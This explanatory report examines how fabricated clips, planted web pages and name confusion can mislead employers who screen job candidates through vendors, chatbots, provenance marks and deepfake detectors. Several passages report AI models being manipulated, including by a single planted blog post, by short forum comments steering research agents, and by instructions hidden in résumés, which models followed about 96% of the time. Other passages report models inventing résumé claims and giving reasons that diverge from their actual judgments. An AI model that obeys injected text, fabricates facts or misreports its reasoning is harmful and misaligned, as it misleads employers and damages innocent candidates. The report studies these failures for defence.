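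Employers read some reports more carefully than others. Fama's *Dashboard Overview* explains that reports with behaviour flags, keyword hits or relevant articles go to a "Pending Review" section, while the rest go straight to "Reviewed". The nurse's report therefore stands out before anyone opens it. Ferretly's *AI-Powered Social Media Screening* calls a flag "a starting point for review" and leaves the decision to the customer. That is sensible if the customer then investigates. But the hospital bought the report so that its staff wouldn't have to search the internet themselves, and it may assume that the vendor has already checked the contents.

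### Monitoring after hiring

If the impostor waits until the nurse has the job, she may still be exposed, because vendors now sell repeat screening of employees. Fama (2025) launched its version that August, arguing that nearly one in four incidents of workplace violence involves a current employee. Ferretly's continuous screening checks new posts on a schedule and emails the employer when it flags one. Other services monitor official records, and Bloomberg Law's *Employers Need to Grasp Risks of Continuous Monitoring Services* mentions alerts about arrests, credit history, litigation and terrorist watch lists.

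A single check before hiring can find only fakes that already exist. With monthly rescreening, a fake made at any point in the nurse's employment can reach her employer, including one made by a colleague who wants her job.

Repeat screening can also prolong an early mistake. According to Fama's *Product Release Notes*, each rescreen looks for new profiles and automatically includes the ones from earlier screens. If Fama accepted the impostor's account the first time, it will keep collecting whatever the impostor posts next. The rescreens report only new content, so if Instagram deletes the account, the next report may be empty, but the hospital would still have the first report, with the clip in it, in its files.

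## What happens when a recruiter asks a chatbot about a candidate?

A recruiter can skip the screening company and type the nurse's name into a chatbot. The chatbot combines what its language model retained from training with what it finds on the web at that moment, and writes a few confident-sounding paragraphs. These can be false because someone planted a fake page, the model confused the nurse with another woman of the same name, or the model made something up, and the answer looks much the same in all three cases.

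### What the model retained from training

A language model stores facts in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it best retains facts that appear often in its training text. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models on 1,311 questions about facts of increasing obscurity. Some questions named a computer scientist and asked for their field and one checkable detail, such as a paper or a co-author. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably answer these questions about researchers with only 10 to 50 citations. Most nurses, drivers and accountants appear in far less text than those researchers do.

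Better training methods have not improved models' recall of obscure facts. Among 100 open models with known release dates, Li found that newer ones recalled no more of these facts than older ones of the same size, although larger models recalled more. The model has probably retained nothing about an ordinary applicant, so its answer depends almost entirely on the search.

### What it finds on the web

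A search returns a list of pages, each with a title and a few lines of text called a snippet. The model can open the pages or answer from the snippets.

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested models on 225 facts that had changed since their training, such as a footballer's club or a company's chief executive. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, opened no pages in 53.6% of its searches. When asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal, it ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, with a link to PayPal's own site, although someone else had become CEO five months earlier.

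Luna still got 93.5% of the plain questions right, so searching usually works well. It seems to work better when the model reads the pages. Across seven model set-ups given the same search results, 6.4% of answers written from snippets alone were out of date, compared with 1.3% when the model had opened a page and cited it. The models chose when to open a page, so some of that gap may come from easier questions. But one model endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims about athletes when it had to find the right page itself, and none when the researchers gave it the page.

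A fake article about the nurse would have its accusation in the headline, which appears in the search results. The signs that something is wrong, such as a blog with no other posts and no named author, are on the page itself.

### When the evidence conflicts

Suppose the search finds the fake article and also a page from the hospital that praises the nurse. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied conflicts like this with 13 open models and 7,440 pairs of contradictory tables about fictional people, places and organisations. Each table was attributed to a government agency, a newspaper, a social-media user or a private individual. The models generally preferred government to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals.

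This would help the nurse if it were reliable, but it failed when the researchers repeated the weaker source. When the same social-media table appeared twice, every model moved towards it and away from the government's version, even though both copies came from one account. When the researchers instead listed two agreeing accounts above a single table, the models mostly stayed with the government's version. They were responding to the repeated text rather than to the number of witnesses. An impostor who copies a false story onto a second site might therefore sway a chatbot, even though the copy adds no evidence.

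Most of the models also rarely chose "Can't be answered", although nothing in the tables could settle the conflict. These were small or older models answering multiple-choice questions without step-by-step reasoning, so current commercial chatbots may do better. Schuster and colleagues also showed that extra training can remove most of the repetition effect in one small model.

Ranking sources by reliability helps only if a more reliable source contradicts the fabricated claim. If someone falsely claims that a nurse mocked a patient, no government agency will have a page stating that the nurse never did.

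The wording of the question may matter too. Walters and colleagues gave three open models a footballer's current Wikipedia page and a list of facts that included his old club, then measured how strongly each layer favoured each club. In two of the models' failures, the new club was ahead at first, but the old one overtook it in the final layers. The old club was in the prompt and probably also in what the models had retained from training, so the experiment can't separate the two influences. But a recruiter who asks "Is this the nurse who was sacked for mocking a patient?" also puts a claim in the prompt, and a good source may not stop the chatbot from accepting it.

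### How one fake page becomes most of the evidence

In early 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published an article on his personal website ranking technology journalists by how well they eat hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. Within a day ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews repeated the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude did not, according to Futurism. The OECD's incident record, *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), is dated that February.

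This was one reporter's test, and the question was unusual. Nobody else had written about hot-dog eating among technology journalists, so no other source contradicted him. That limits what we can learn from the test about famous people, but the test is a fairly good model of an ordinary applicant's situation. If the nurse's online record consists of a LinkedIn page and a line in a hospital newsletter, one fake article is a third of what the chatbot can find, and the only part that makes an interesting story.

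Germain made a second page about traffic officers who are good at hula-hooping. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the interviewer searches for the topic during the conversation, and the AI Overview returns two invented officers, a sergeant in Portland and an officer in Miami, with names and feats. A reader could easily mistake them for real officers.

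The trick does not always work. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival article that put herself first, and the chatbot still named Germain. He guesses that his claim appeared in more places by then, including several blog posts and his own BBC article, which repeated the claim to say that it was false. If he is right, a candidate who publishes a rebuttal may be adding another copy of the accusation. His explanation would fit the repetition effect in Schuster and colleagues' experiment, but it is only a guess about one failed attempt.

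Both reporters wrote flattering, made-up claims about themselves. Models may be more careful with an accusation of misconduct than with a boast about hot dogs, but testing this properly would require publishing a damaging lie about a real person.

In one fraud case, AI summaries repeated a false claim to people who were trying to check it. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) reports FBI allegations that a man in Oregon posed as a San Francisco 49ers player and, with an accomplice, took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women. Some of the women grew suspicious and looked him up. According to the court document, his own false posts led search engines and AI to "occasionally" state that he was a "bonafide 49ers player". The word "occasionally" suggests that the answers varied from one search to the next. A football team's list of players is easy to find, so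 a planted claim can get through even when good evidence against it exists.

ProPublica's *How Google And AI Nearly Made A Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (2026) describes how reporters saw through a fake of this kind. While investigating a Texas businessman, they found a website for a company he had registered, which claimed more than 850 employees and six storage hubs around the world. Google's AI Overview treated the company as genuine and listed it among the winners of an industry award. The reporters had already spent weeks on the man's lawsuits and property records, so the company's claimed size surprised them. They found no trace of its executives, and its phone numbers were dead when they called. One of the numbers was also listed online for a baklava caterer. Finally, they saw in the site's code that an AI website builder had made it. A recruiter with 60 applications to review is unlikely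 to make these checks.

False claims in forums and comment threads can also end up in a chatbot's answer. A Cornell Tech study found that user-written text as short as 13 words could change the reports of AI research agents, which search the web and write cited reports, according to Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy*. The researchers ran the full test on three open-source agents but not on OpenAI's or Google's, because testing those would have meant publishing altered content on the open web, according to Search Engine Land.

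Studies of the sources AI search cites are more reassuring, at least for popular topics. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025), only 0.7% of the sources cited by the best assistant, Perplexity, had low credibility. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) estimates that about 16% of the sources cited in answers on politics, health and the environment were AI-generated, though that doesn't make them false. But a chatbot can choose from thousands of competent pages on those subjects, and far fewer about the nurse.

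Candidates can also make their own side of the story harder to find by blocking AI crawlers from their websites. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that AI search was significantly less likely to cite websites that block Google's AI crawler. Scott Shambaugh's blog blocks AI scrapers, and many people do the same to protect their writing. If the person who attacks them leaves a site open to crawlers, the chatbot may find only the attack.

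### When two people become one

Ashley MacIsaac lost a concert because an AI Overview mixed him up with another man with the same surname. Such an answer can be wrong even when every page it draws on is accurate and nobody has planted false information.

Shared names cause problems in studies of academics. Li dropped test questions about people with common names because several researchers shared those names. *Remembering Unequally* (2025), which asked models to list scholars' co-authors, warns that the models may confuse authors who have common names.

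*Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, provides a more direct test. It used two Claude models, Haiku and Sonnet, to judge which of 372 pairs of similar names referred to the same person. The models were given each pair's names, main journals, sample paper titles and shared co-authors. They agreed on only 42% of the pairs, and in most of those cases both were unsure. Sonnet judged 154 pairs to be the same person and Haiku only 42. Both were confident about the same seven matches, and one of those was wrong. The two researchers had different Korean given names, but they had worked in the same laboratory and shared co-authors, which misled both models.

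These were borderline pairs, so the rates are a poor guide to an average name. The wrong match is more useful because it came from the kind of detail a recruiter would add to narrow a search. If two nurses called Maria Garcia have worked at the same hospital, adding the hospital's name won't separate them.

Software can handle shared names better by flagging the ambiguity. *mimeo* (2026), a tool that collects an expert's public writing, first runs a search and uses a model to check whether the name belongs to several notable people. If it does, the user must pick one, and the program stops if no user is present. The check covers notable people, though, and a private person's namesakes may not show up in one search. None of this work measures how often commercial chatbots merge two private people into one.

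### When the model makes something up

A model can also make a claim that no page contains, and a little information about the subject seems to be enough to trigger this. Li recalls that in 2024 GPT-4o had learned that a Chinese university's hacking contest existed, but made up names for its challenges. False claims about people can be much worse. ChatGPT falsely described a Norwegian man as a murderer, which led to a data-protection complaint.

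The best figures from hiring are for rewriting résumés, not for answering recruiters' questions about candidates. Takano (2026), in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, had a Claude model tailor 10 synthetic résumés to two job adverts each, three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 180 runs. In the 60 runs with an ordinary prompt, 58 of the rewritten résumés (96.7%) contained at least one unsupported claim, and the average was 6.8.

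"Fabrication" is a broad term here, covering invented identities, skills missing from the original résumé, inflated job titles or numbers, entirely new claims, and dropped qualifiers, such as changing "basic Python" to "Python". The prompt also asked for improvement, which invites embellishment. The 96.7% therefore doesn't measure how often chatbots invent misconduct, and most of the inventions flattered the candidate.

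Even made-up qualifications can harm a candidate. If an interviewer asks a nurse about a certificate that the chatbot invented, she will seem to have lied on her application.

Takano also put one requirement in each advert that the résumé did not meet. In 47% of the runs set aside for human review, the rewritten résumé implied, before any human correction, that the candidate met that requirement. The résumés contained no names, and the model invented one in six of the 60 ordinary runs. A strict instruction not to add facts cut the share of résumés with a fabrication to 50%. Takano, the only reviewer, then checked another set by hand against a list of true claims, which a recruiter reading a chatbot's biography does not have. Takano caught every invented identity but removed only about 55% of the plausible new claims.

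Models also misreport articles included in their input. Sims's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* reports that the BBC and other European news organisations found errors in about 45% of chatbot answers based on news stories. A chatbot could therefore summarise an accurate article about a false accusation inaccurately.

A model's explanation of its own judgment can also be unreliable. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) gave four models 210 résumés for 14 jobs and asked for judgments in six formats, including pass or fail, a score and a ranking. Scores generally reflected real differences in qualifications better than pass or fail did. When the models compared two résumés head-to-head, the order of the résumés significantly affected which one won. Changing the candidate's name made little or no difference. But the models' decisions often diverged from the reasons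 they gave. If a recruiter asks the chatbot whether the video affected its view of the nurse, an answer of "no" is weak evidence of whether it did.

The same audit found that models followed instructions hidden in a résumé about 96% of the time when the system did nothing to separate candidates' text from the employer's rules. Clear separation reduced this to below 6%. The audit did not test web pages, but a page about a candidate is also text from outside the company, and someone other than the candidate may have written it.

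### Would a citation give the fake away?

Whether opening the cited link exposes an error depends on what went wrong. If the model merged two people or invented a claim, the recruiter will often find that the page is about someone else or doesn't mention the claim. Walters and colleagues found something similar for outdated answers. When a model had to give a source, 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated claims led to a page that contradicted the claim, compared with 6 of 694 for current claims.

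A planted page is harder to detect because the chatbot's link leads to a page that supports its answer. The recruiter has to doubt the page itself, which the chatbot has already used as a source.

Germain says people rarely click on the links in AI answers. *Search Arena* (2025), which collected more than 24,000 paired conversations with AI search systems, found that the number of citations influenced which answer users preferred, even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims. Extra links can make a bad answer more persuasive to a recruiter who doesn't open them.

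### What newer models have improved

Takano reran the ordinary prompt 20 times with a newer model, Claude Fable 5. The model invented no identities, and it claimed the missing requirement in 10.5% of cases, down from 47%. But 18 of the 20 résumés still contained something unsupported, and the average number of findings fell only from 6.8 to 4.65. The fall in the most serious errors is encouraging, though 20 runs is a small sample.

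Better search may help more against planted pages than better reasoning. In *SourceBench* (2026), a model without step-by-step reasoning but with a good search tool beat a reasoning model with a worse one. According to *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026), Google's spam policies now explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, although the company calls the change a clarification of rules it already enforced. Such a rule may work against companies that publish hundreds of pages to promote their products, but a single false article about a nurse gives a spam filter much less to detect.

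## What can provenance signals tell a screening tool?

A provenance signal can show that AI made a clip, but a missing one shows almost nothing. Even a valid signature from a real camera does not mean the caption is true. Neither Ferretly nor Fama mentions reading these signals, although anyone can check some of them for free.

### Content Credentials

Content Credentials are signed metadata that record how a file was made and edited. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

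When a camera, editing program or AI generator saves a file, it writes a manifest, a list of statements about the file, such as which tool produced it and whether AI was involved. It adds a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if the contents change. It then signs the manifest with a secret key, and a certificate links that key to its owner. The owner is usually a company, so the credentials on a Sora video name OpenAI, not the person who typed the prompt.

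To check a file, a program called a validator recalculates the hash and tests the signature. Documentation on Docs.rs for a C2PA programming library lists three possible results. "Invalid" means the record is malformed or fails the checks, "valid" means it is intact, and "trusted" means the signer's certificate also traces back to an authority on an approved list. An impostor with a home-made certificate could therefore get "valid" but not "trusted". Both results concern only the record and its signer, and C2PA (2025) says that credentials do not indicate whether the recorded information is true.

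A broken signature doesn't show that the content is fake. Someone may have tampered with the file, but they may also have cropped it in a program that doesn't update the record, or the certificate may have expired. A trusted timestamp can prevent the last problem by showing that the file was signed while the certificate was valid, but timestamps are optional. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes an image from the Arizona Secretary of State's pilot project that passed verification in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. A screening company should treat a broken signature as a reason to ask for the original.

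A signed camera file shows that a particular kind of device recorded the picture. If a colleague photographed a nurse laughing during her break and posted the picture with the caption "Laughing at a dying patient", the signature would pass every check because the photograph is real. It would also pass if the colleague pointed a signing camera at a deepfake playing on a monitor.

The signature may also mislead. Golaszewski and colleagues report that Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one validator still reported the signature as valid, while another reported it as invalid. The researchers also changed the GPS location in a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, which the validator did not detect, and found that an attacker could replace the trusted timestamp. They advise against relying on C2PA yet for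 journalism or legal evidence. The January 2026 version of the specification included some of their suggestions, but the April version addressed none of their remaining concerns.

These attacks are a bigger problem for camera credentials than for AI credentials. Someone who wants to ruin the nurse would gain from making a fake look like camera footage, but has no reason to falsely label real footage as AI-made. Someone caught on a genuine recording would have a reason to do that, because they could then disown it.

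Very few genuine recordings have a camera signature. Leica released the first consumer camera with Content Credentials only in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A screening tool that flagged every unsigned video as suspect would flag nearly all the genuine ones.

Signed originals could still help some candidates, such as the manager whose words an editor reversed by cutting "never". If the manager has the full recording with a valid signature, a reviewer can compare it with the edited version. This would not help the nurse, who has no original to offer.

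### Invisible watermarks

An invisible watermark is a pattern hidden in the content itself instead of in metadata attached to it. Google's SynthID is the best-known example. For images, a neural network changes the pixels too slightly for people to notice, and a matching detector looks for the pattern. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way by October 2025.

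Unlike a deepfake detector, this kind of detector can find only a mark that a generator deliberately put there.

The company that adds a watermark usually controls who can read it. Google at first let only trusted testers use its image checker. By September 2026 anyone could ask its Gemini chatbot to look for SynthID, Google's watermark, and OpenAI offered a checker for images. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, used both checkers on 17 files they had made with ten popular AI tools. Four contained SynthID, including images from OpenAI and Runway, so finding the mark doesn't prove that Google's own tools made the image. A check for SynthID would have found nothing in the other 13, although AI had made them too.

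A watermark is strong evidence that AI was used. In five tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, Gemini recognised Google-made images every time, even after the visible watermark was gone. But a watermark isn't complete proof. Microsoft's report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) explains that an attacker can copy one from one file to another. An AI mark can also appear on a substantially true picture. If the nurse uses an AI tool to replace the background of her portrait, the mark doesn't show that the portrait misrepresents her, and nobody should count it against her.

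Only the voice in the nurse's clip is fake, so the tool would also have to look for a watermark in the audio, because a search of the video frames would find nothing. That would take a detector from the company that made the voice-cloning tool, and the screening company has no way of knowing which company that was. IPTC, the news industry's standards body for metadata, recommends that AI generators write their disclosures in two metadata formats so that more platforms will pick them up, but nothing similar exists yet for watermarks.

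### Platform labels

A platform can label a post as AI-generated because the uploader said so, because the platform's own AI tool made the file, or because its software found credentials or other marks. YouTube also has an internal detection system, and lets creators remove labels based on that system alone, but not labels based on more reliable signals.

A label is good evidence that AI was involved, but it is less precise than a signature. A reader needs to know who applied it and why, which only some platforms show. Labels are also easy to miss. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 40% of Instagram's AI labels and 18% of YouTube's were visible only in the post's description, which takes a click or two to open.

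An impostor is unlikely to label their fake, so the nurse would depend on the platform to do it. The researchers collected posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube at the end of August 2026 and examined 500 of them by hand. Among posts found with keywords such as "police" and "politician", only 14 of 43 deepfakes (33%) had a platform label. The researchers may have missed the most convincing fakes, so the true share with labels could be lower.

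A missing label is only weak evidence that a clip is genuine. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 damaging clips are fake, and that platforms label 33% of the fakes and wrongly label 1% of the genuine clips. About 7% of the unlabeled clips would then be fake, compared with 10% of all the clips. The 100 in 1,000 and 1% figures are assumptions.

- Of the 42 labelled clips, 33 would be fake, or 79%.
- Of the 958 unlabelled clips, 67 would be fake, or 7%.

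A label raises the chance that content is fake from 10% to 79%, while the absence of a label lowers it only to 7%. That 7% would be even closer to 10% if the forger removed the marks before posting. A fake made without AI would have no AI mark to find.

### Account history

An account's age, verification and past posts are evidence about who controls it. They are often the only provenance evidence for a written post, and checking them requires no special software.

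An account's long history is good evidence that it belongs to the nurse if that history fits what other people know about her, for example if colleagues have been replying to her there for years. It doesn't prove that she wrote every post, since someone may have broken into the account. Age alone is weaker evidence, because a person can buy an old account and rename it.

An account with a short history could belong to an impostor or to a nurse who joined Instagram last month. Comparing the date the account opened with the date she applied for the job is more useful. An account that opened the week after she applied is worth a phone call to her, especially if she already has a much older account.

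A verification badge is strong evidence of who opened an account if the platform compared an identity document with the profile, but a badge sold with a subscription shows mainly that somebody paid. The lack of a badge means little, because most people never apply for one. Instagram has an optional "AI creator" label for whole accounts, but account holders apply it themselves, so an impostor would leave it off.

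When a damaging clip is on someone else's account, as the clip of Eric Eiswert was, the account's history is about the person who posted it. Someone who has run a page for years can still share a fake they received that morning.

### Do the marks survive uploading?

Provenance signals often don't survive posting to social platforms, and results vary widely between platforms. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted AI images and videos on five platforms to see which they would label. The same month, The Washington Post posted a single Sora video for *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) and checked whether its Content Credentials survived. Indicator repeated its audit in March 2026, and Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded 17 files on September 21.

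| Test | What they uploaded | What the platforms labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube | 169 posts (33%); Pinterest did best, at 55% |
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video on eight platforms | Only YouTube disclosed it, in the description |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 images and videos on the same five platforms as in October | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 |
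| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files, making 59 uploads | 36 uploads (61%): Instagram 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17, YouTube 5 of 8 |

Labelling seems to be improving, especially on Instagram, but the tests used different AI tools and the last one was small. All four tests also used files whose origin nobody had tried to hide. That probably explains why the platforms labelled 61% of the September uploads but only 33% of the deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found in the wild.

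One cause of the failures is that platforms look for different marks. IPTC's analysis of the March results suggests that Instagram read a standard metadata field and ignored C2PA, while LinkedIn did the reverse, so the same file could be labelled on only one of the two sites. Results also change over time. YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI in the March audit but missed the one OpenAI video in the September test, despite its intact credentials.

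Platforms also remove the marks themselves. All eight platforms in the Post's test stripped the Content Credentials. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts, most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's checkers could read. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file.

A file can lose its credentials before anyone uploads it. A reporter for The Decoder found that Sora's download button kept the credentials, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a file without them. Screenshots drop them too, because a screenshot is a new image. *Media Integrity and Authentication* adds that someone can paste the Content Credentials logo onto a picture that has none, so a logo in a screenshot doesn't prove that the original picture had credentials.

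### What a screening company would receive

The table shows what would probably be left at each stage if the impostor's voice-cloning tool had added both Content Credentials and an audio watermark. The September test covered images and video, so the audio watermark entries are less certain.

| What the company has | Content Credentials | Audio watermark | Platform label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file straight from the tool | Present | Present | None yet |
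| A copy saved from the impostor's post | Probably gone | May survive | On the page, if the platform added one |
| A copy that someone reposted elsewhere | Probably gone | May survive | Depends on the second platform |
| A screenshot in the report | Gone | Gone, as there is no sound | Only if it was on the screen |
| A transcript | Gone | Gone | Gone |

The company will almost never have the file in the first row. It collects the version the platform serves to the public, and its classifier works partly from the transcript, which has no marks. When the hospital opens the report, the only provenance signal left may be a small label in a screenshot.

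Rijsbosch and colleagues extracted labels from the data and page code behind each post, including labels that appeared only in the description. A screening tool could do the same and also save the video with its sound, the account's details and the date of collection. If the platform later deletes the account, the saved copy may be the only one left to test.

### The labelling laws

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make sure people can detect the mark. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply. Content generated before August 2 needs no mark, so an older fake of the nurse can stay online unmarked.

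The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give realistic speech in a specific person's voice as an example of output that providers must mark, which would cover the nurse's clip. The person who makes a deepfake must separately disclose it, unless they are acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. The Commission's examples of exempt use include individuals who make deepfakes and share them on social media. A colleague with a grudge may therefore have no duty under Article 50 to label the clip, although other laws still apply. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

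A voluntary code of practice published in June 2026 sets out how to comply. It asks providers to use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and to offer free detection, according to IPTC (2026). By February 2, 2027, providers must also have a way to direct people to the right detector, so that nobody has to try them all. Such a system would solve much of the problem with the nurse's audio. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on November 18, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

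The code requires a watermark in text only for free-form passages longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, according to the law firm Freshfields. An invented article about the nurse could be long enough to require one, but a fake post or a two-sentence accusation would be too short.

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on August 2, 2026. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) explains that it requires AI providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, let users add a visible one, and offer a free public detection tool. The act originally covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. An amendment enacted on September 30, SB 1000, immediately removed that threshold and rewrote the rules on detection and provenance, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

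An earlier amendment, *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*, would make the change most useful to screening companies. From January 1, 2027, it requires large online platforms to show users the provenance data in a post and, where technically feasible, bars them from knowingly stripping data that follows a widely adopted standard. If platforms comply, a copy saved from a post could keep the credentials it loses today.

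None of these rules requires a screening company to read the marks. The Commission says that those who merely receive AI-generated content are not "deployers" under the AI Act, and only encourages them to preserve marks and help people detect such content. A company whose software writes summaries of candidates may have to mark those summaries, but not any clip they describe. California requires large platforms to look for provenance data. Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025) describes these platforms as public-facing, so a business that sells private reports to employers is unlikely to be covered.

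## What does a deepfake detector's flag prove?

A detector's flag shows that a file resembles the AI-made examples the detector was trained on. That is a good reason to examine a damaging clip more closely, but it doesn't prove the clip is fake, and an unflagged clip may still be fake. How likely a flagged clip is to be fake depends on the detector's error rates and on how common fakes were among the files it checked.

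### How detectors reach a score

Developers usually build a detector by training a neural network on many real and fake files until it gives the fakes higher scores. Unlike a watermark checker, a detector has to rely on traces that generators leave by accident.

Some image detectors look for regular patterns between neighbouring pixels, which appear when a generator enlarges a small picture. Others pass the picture through a large general-purpose image model and classify the features it extracts. Many video detectors score individual frames and combine the results. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, took ten frames from each video they tested. *AuViRe* (2025) describes a detector that instead compares the speech with the speaker's face, and counts the whole video as fake if any frame looks forged. Audio detectors analyse the sound wave, or how its frequencies change over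 time, often in pieces a few seconds long.

Text detectors typically estimate how predictable the wording is, because language models tend to choose likely words. A two-sentence post gives them very little to measure. Even a correct result would be weak evidence of whether the post is genuine, since an impostor can type a fake one by hand and the nurse may have asked ChatGPT to polish a real one.

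Detectors for other media have the same problem because they look for signs of AI, not falsehood. The manager's clip with the word "never" cut out contains only his real voice, so a detector has no synthetic speech to find. An image detector could correctly classify the picture in the nurse's clip as genuine, and a hurried reader might assume the cloned voice is genuine too.

### From a score to a flag

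A detector usually gives each item a score between 0 and 1 and flags the item if its score is above a set threshold. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine items. A score of 0.9 doesn't mean that an item has a 90% chance of being fake, because the score doesn't account for how common fakes are among the items under review.

In *VendorBench-100*, Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) tested 36 detectors and chatbot models on 79 fake and 21 genuine images chosen to be difficult, with the threshold for flagging an image as fake set at 0.5. TruthScan, a commercial tool, flagged only 28 of the fakes and none of the genuine images. But its AUC, the chance that it would score a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine image, was 92%, where guessing would give 50%. TruthScan was quite good at telling the two groups apart, but the threshold was too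 high for these images.

The best performer, Neural Defend, caught 77 of the 78 fakes it judged and wrongly flagged three of the 21 genuine images. With so few genuine images, its actual false-alarm rate on similar images could be anywhere from about 3% to 36%.

Accuracy alone can be misleading. GLM-5.2, a general-purpose model, flagged all 21 genuine images as fake and was still 71% accurate, because most of the images were fake. A program that called every image fake would have scored 79%.

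A screening company could in principle choose a better threshold than the default, but it would need a collection of clips like the ones it screens, labeled as real or fake. As Lin and colleagues point out, people who use detectors rarely have that information, and a threshold that works well this year may not work on next year's fakes.

### Error rates on material from real platforms

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test on real-world material. It covers 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people flagged as possibly AI-made in 2024, mostly on social media or through a free checking service. The table gives the results for the most accurate commercial tool in each medium. The false alarm rate is calculated from the published precision, recall and file counts. The last column gives the average AUC of three open-source detectors,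 first on the tests in their original papers and then on the new material.

| Medium | Accuracy | Fakes missed | Genuine items wrongly flagged | Open-source AUC, original tests to real material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 78% | 23% | about 21% | 93% to 55% |
| Audio | 89% | 16% | about 7% | nearly 100% to 51% |
| Images | 86% | 21% | about 4% | 97% to 54% |

On this material, the open-source detectors were barely better than guessing. The commercial tools were much better, but none reached the 90% accuracy that Chandra and colleagues estimate trained human analysts can achieve. The audio figures are probably too favourable because the labels partly depended on the tools being tested. When the researchers couldn't trace a recording to its source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of being fake and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

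The figures may also understate how well detectors work on everyday posts, because people tended to submit items they couldn't judge themselves. The commercial versions tested date from December 2024, and vendors update their products. But the newer tests also found large errors, especially on video.

Lin and colleagues tested commercial tools in September 2025 on political images and videos that had circulated on social media. The best image tool, Reality Defender, was 93.5% accurate and missed 5.5% of the fakes. All three video tools were less accurate than calling every video fake would have been. The published percentages imply that Hive's tool missed 93 of the 141 fake videos and wrongly flagged three of the 32 genuine ones, while AI or Not missed 24 fakes and wrongly flagged 19 genuine videos. AI or Not would therefore be more likely to catch a fake used against a candidate, but also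 more likely to flag an employer's genuine recording.

Some companies in that test advertised accuracy above 98%, while four of the tools scored below 65%. A vendor's figure may be correct for its own test files. *AuViRe*'s detector had an AUC of 99.9% on academic test sets and 75.5% on videos from social media.

### Why the results drop

Old training data is one cause, since a detector trained on fakes from 2021 generators may miss a fake clip from 2026. When Chandra and colleagues retrained the open-source detectors on part of their collection, the best audio model reached 86% accuracy and the best video model 75%, close to the commercial tools.

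Ordinary editing can also cause detectors to make mistakes. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one detector's accuracy fell from 99% on a laboratory set to 69% on clips from platforms such as TikTok and YouTube. Subtitles, logos, stickers and scrolling comments all made detection worse. When the researchers tested another detector on retouched images, heavy face brightening raised the share of fakes it missed from 22% to 35%, and heavy skin smoothing raised the share of genuine images it wrongly flagged from 27% to 39%. A detector could therefore flag a candidate's real photo as fake because they used a beauty filter.

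Compression also matters because platforms apply it to almost everything people upload. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, report that ordinary JPEG compression can significantly reduce a detector's performance. In the audio that Chandra and colleagues tested, background music lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points, mostly because the detectors missed more fakes. An impostor who put a popular song under the nurse's cloned voice could therefore evade a detector without intending to.

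### What makes a detector usable

WITNESS, a human rights organisation, runs a service that connects journalists and fact-checkers with forensic experts. Its experience led to the benchmark in *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025), which is an unscored checklist. The checklist covers whether a tool works on the poor-quality files people share, explains its results, is accessible to its intended users, treats different groups fairly, stays up to date, and fits into a wider verification process.

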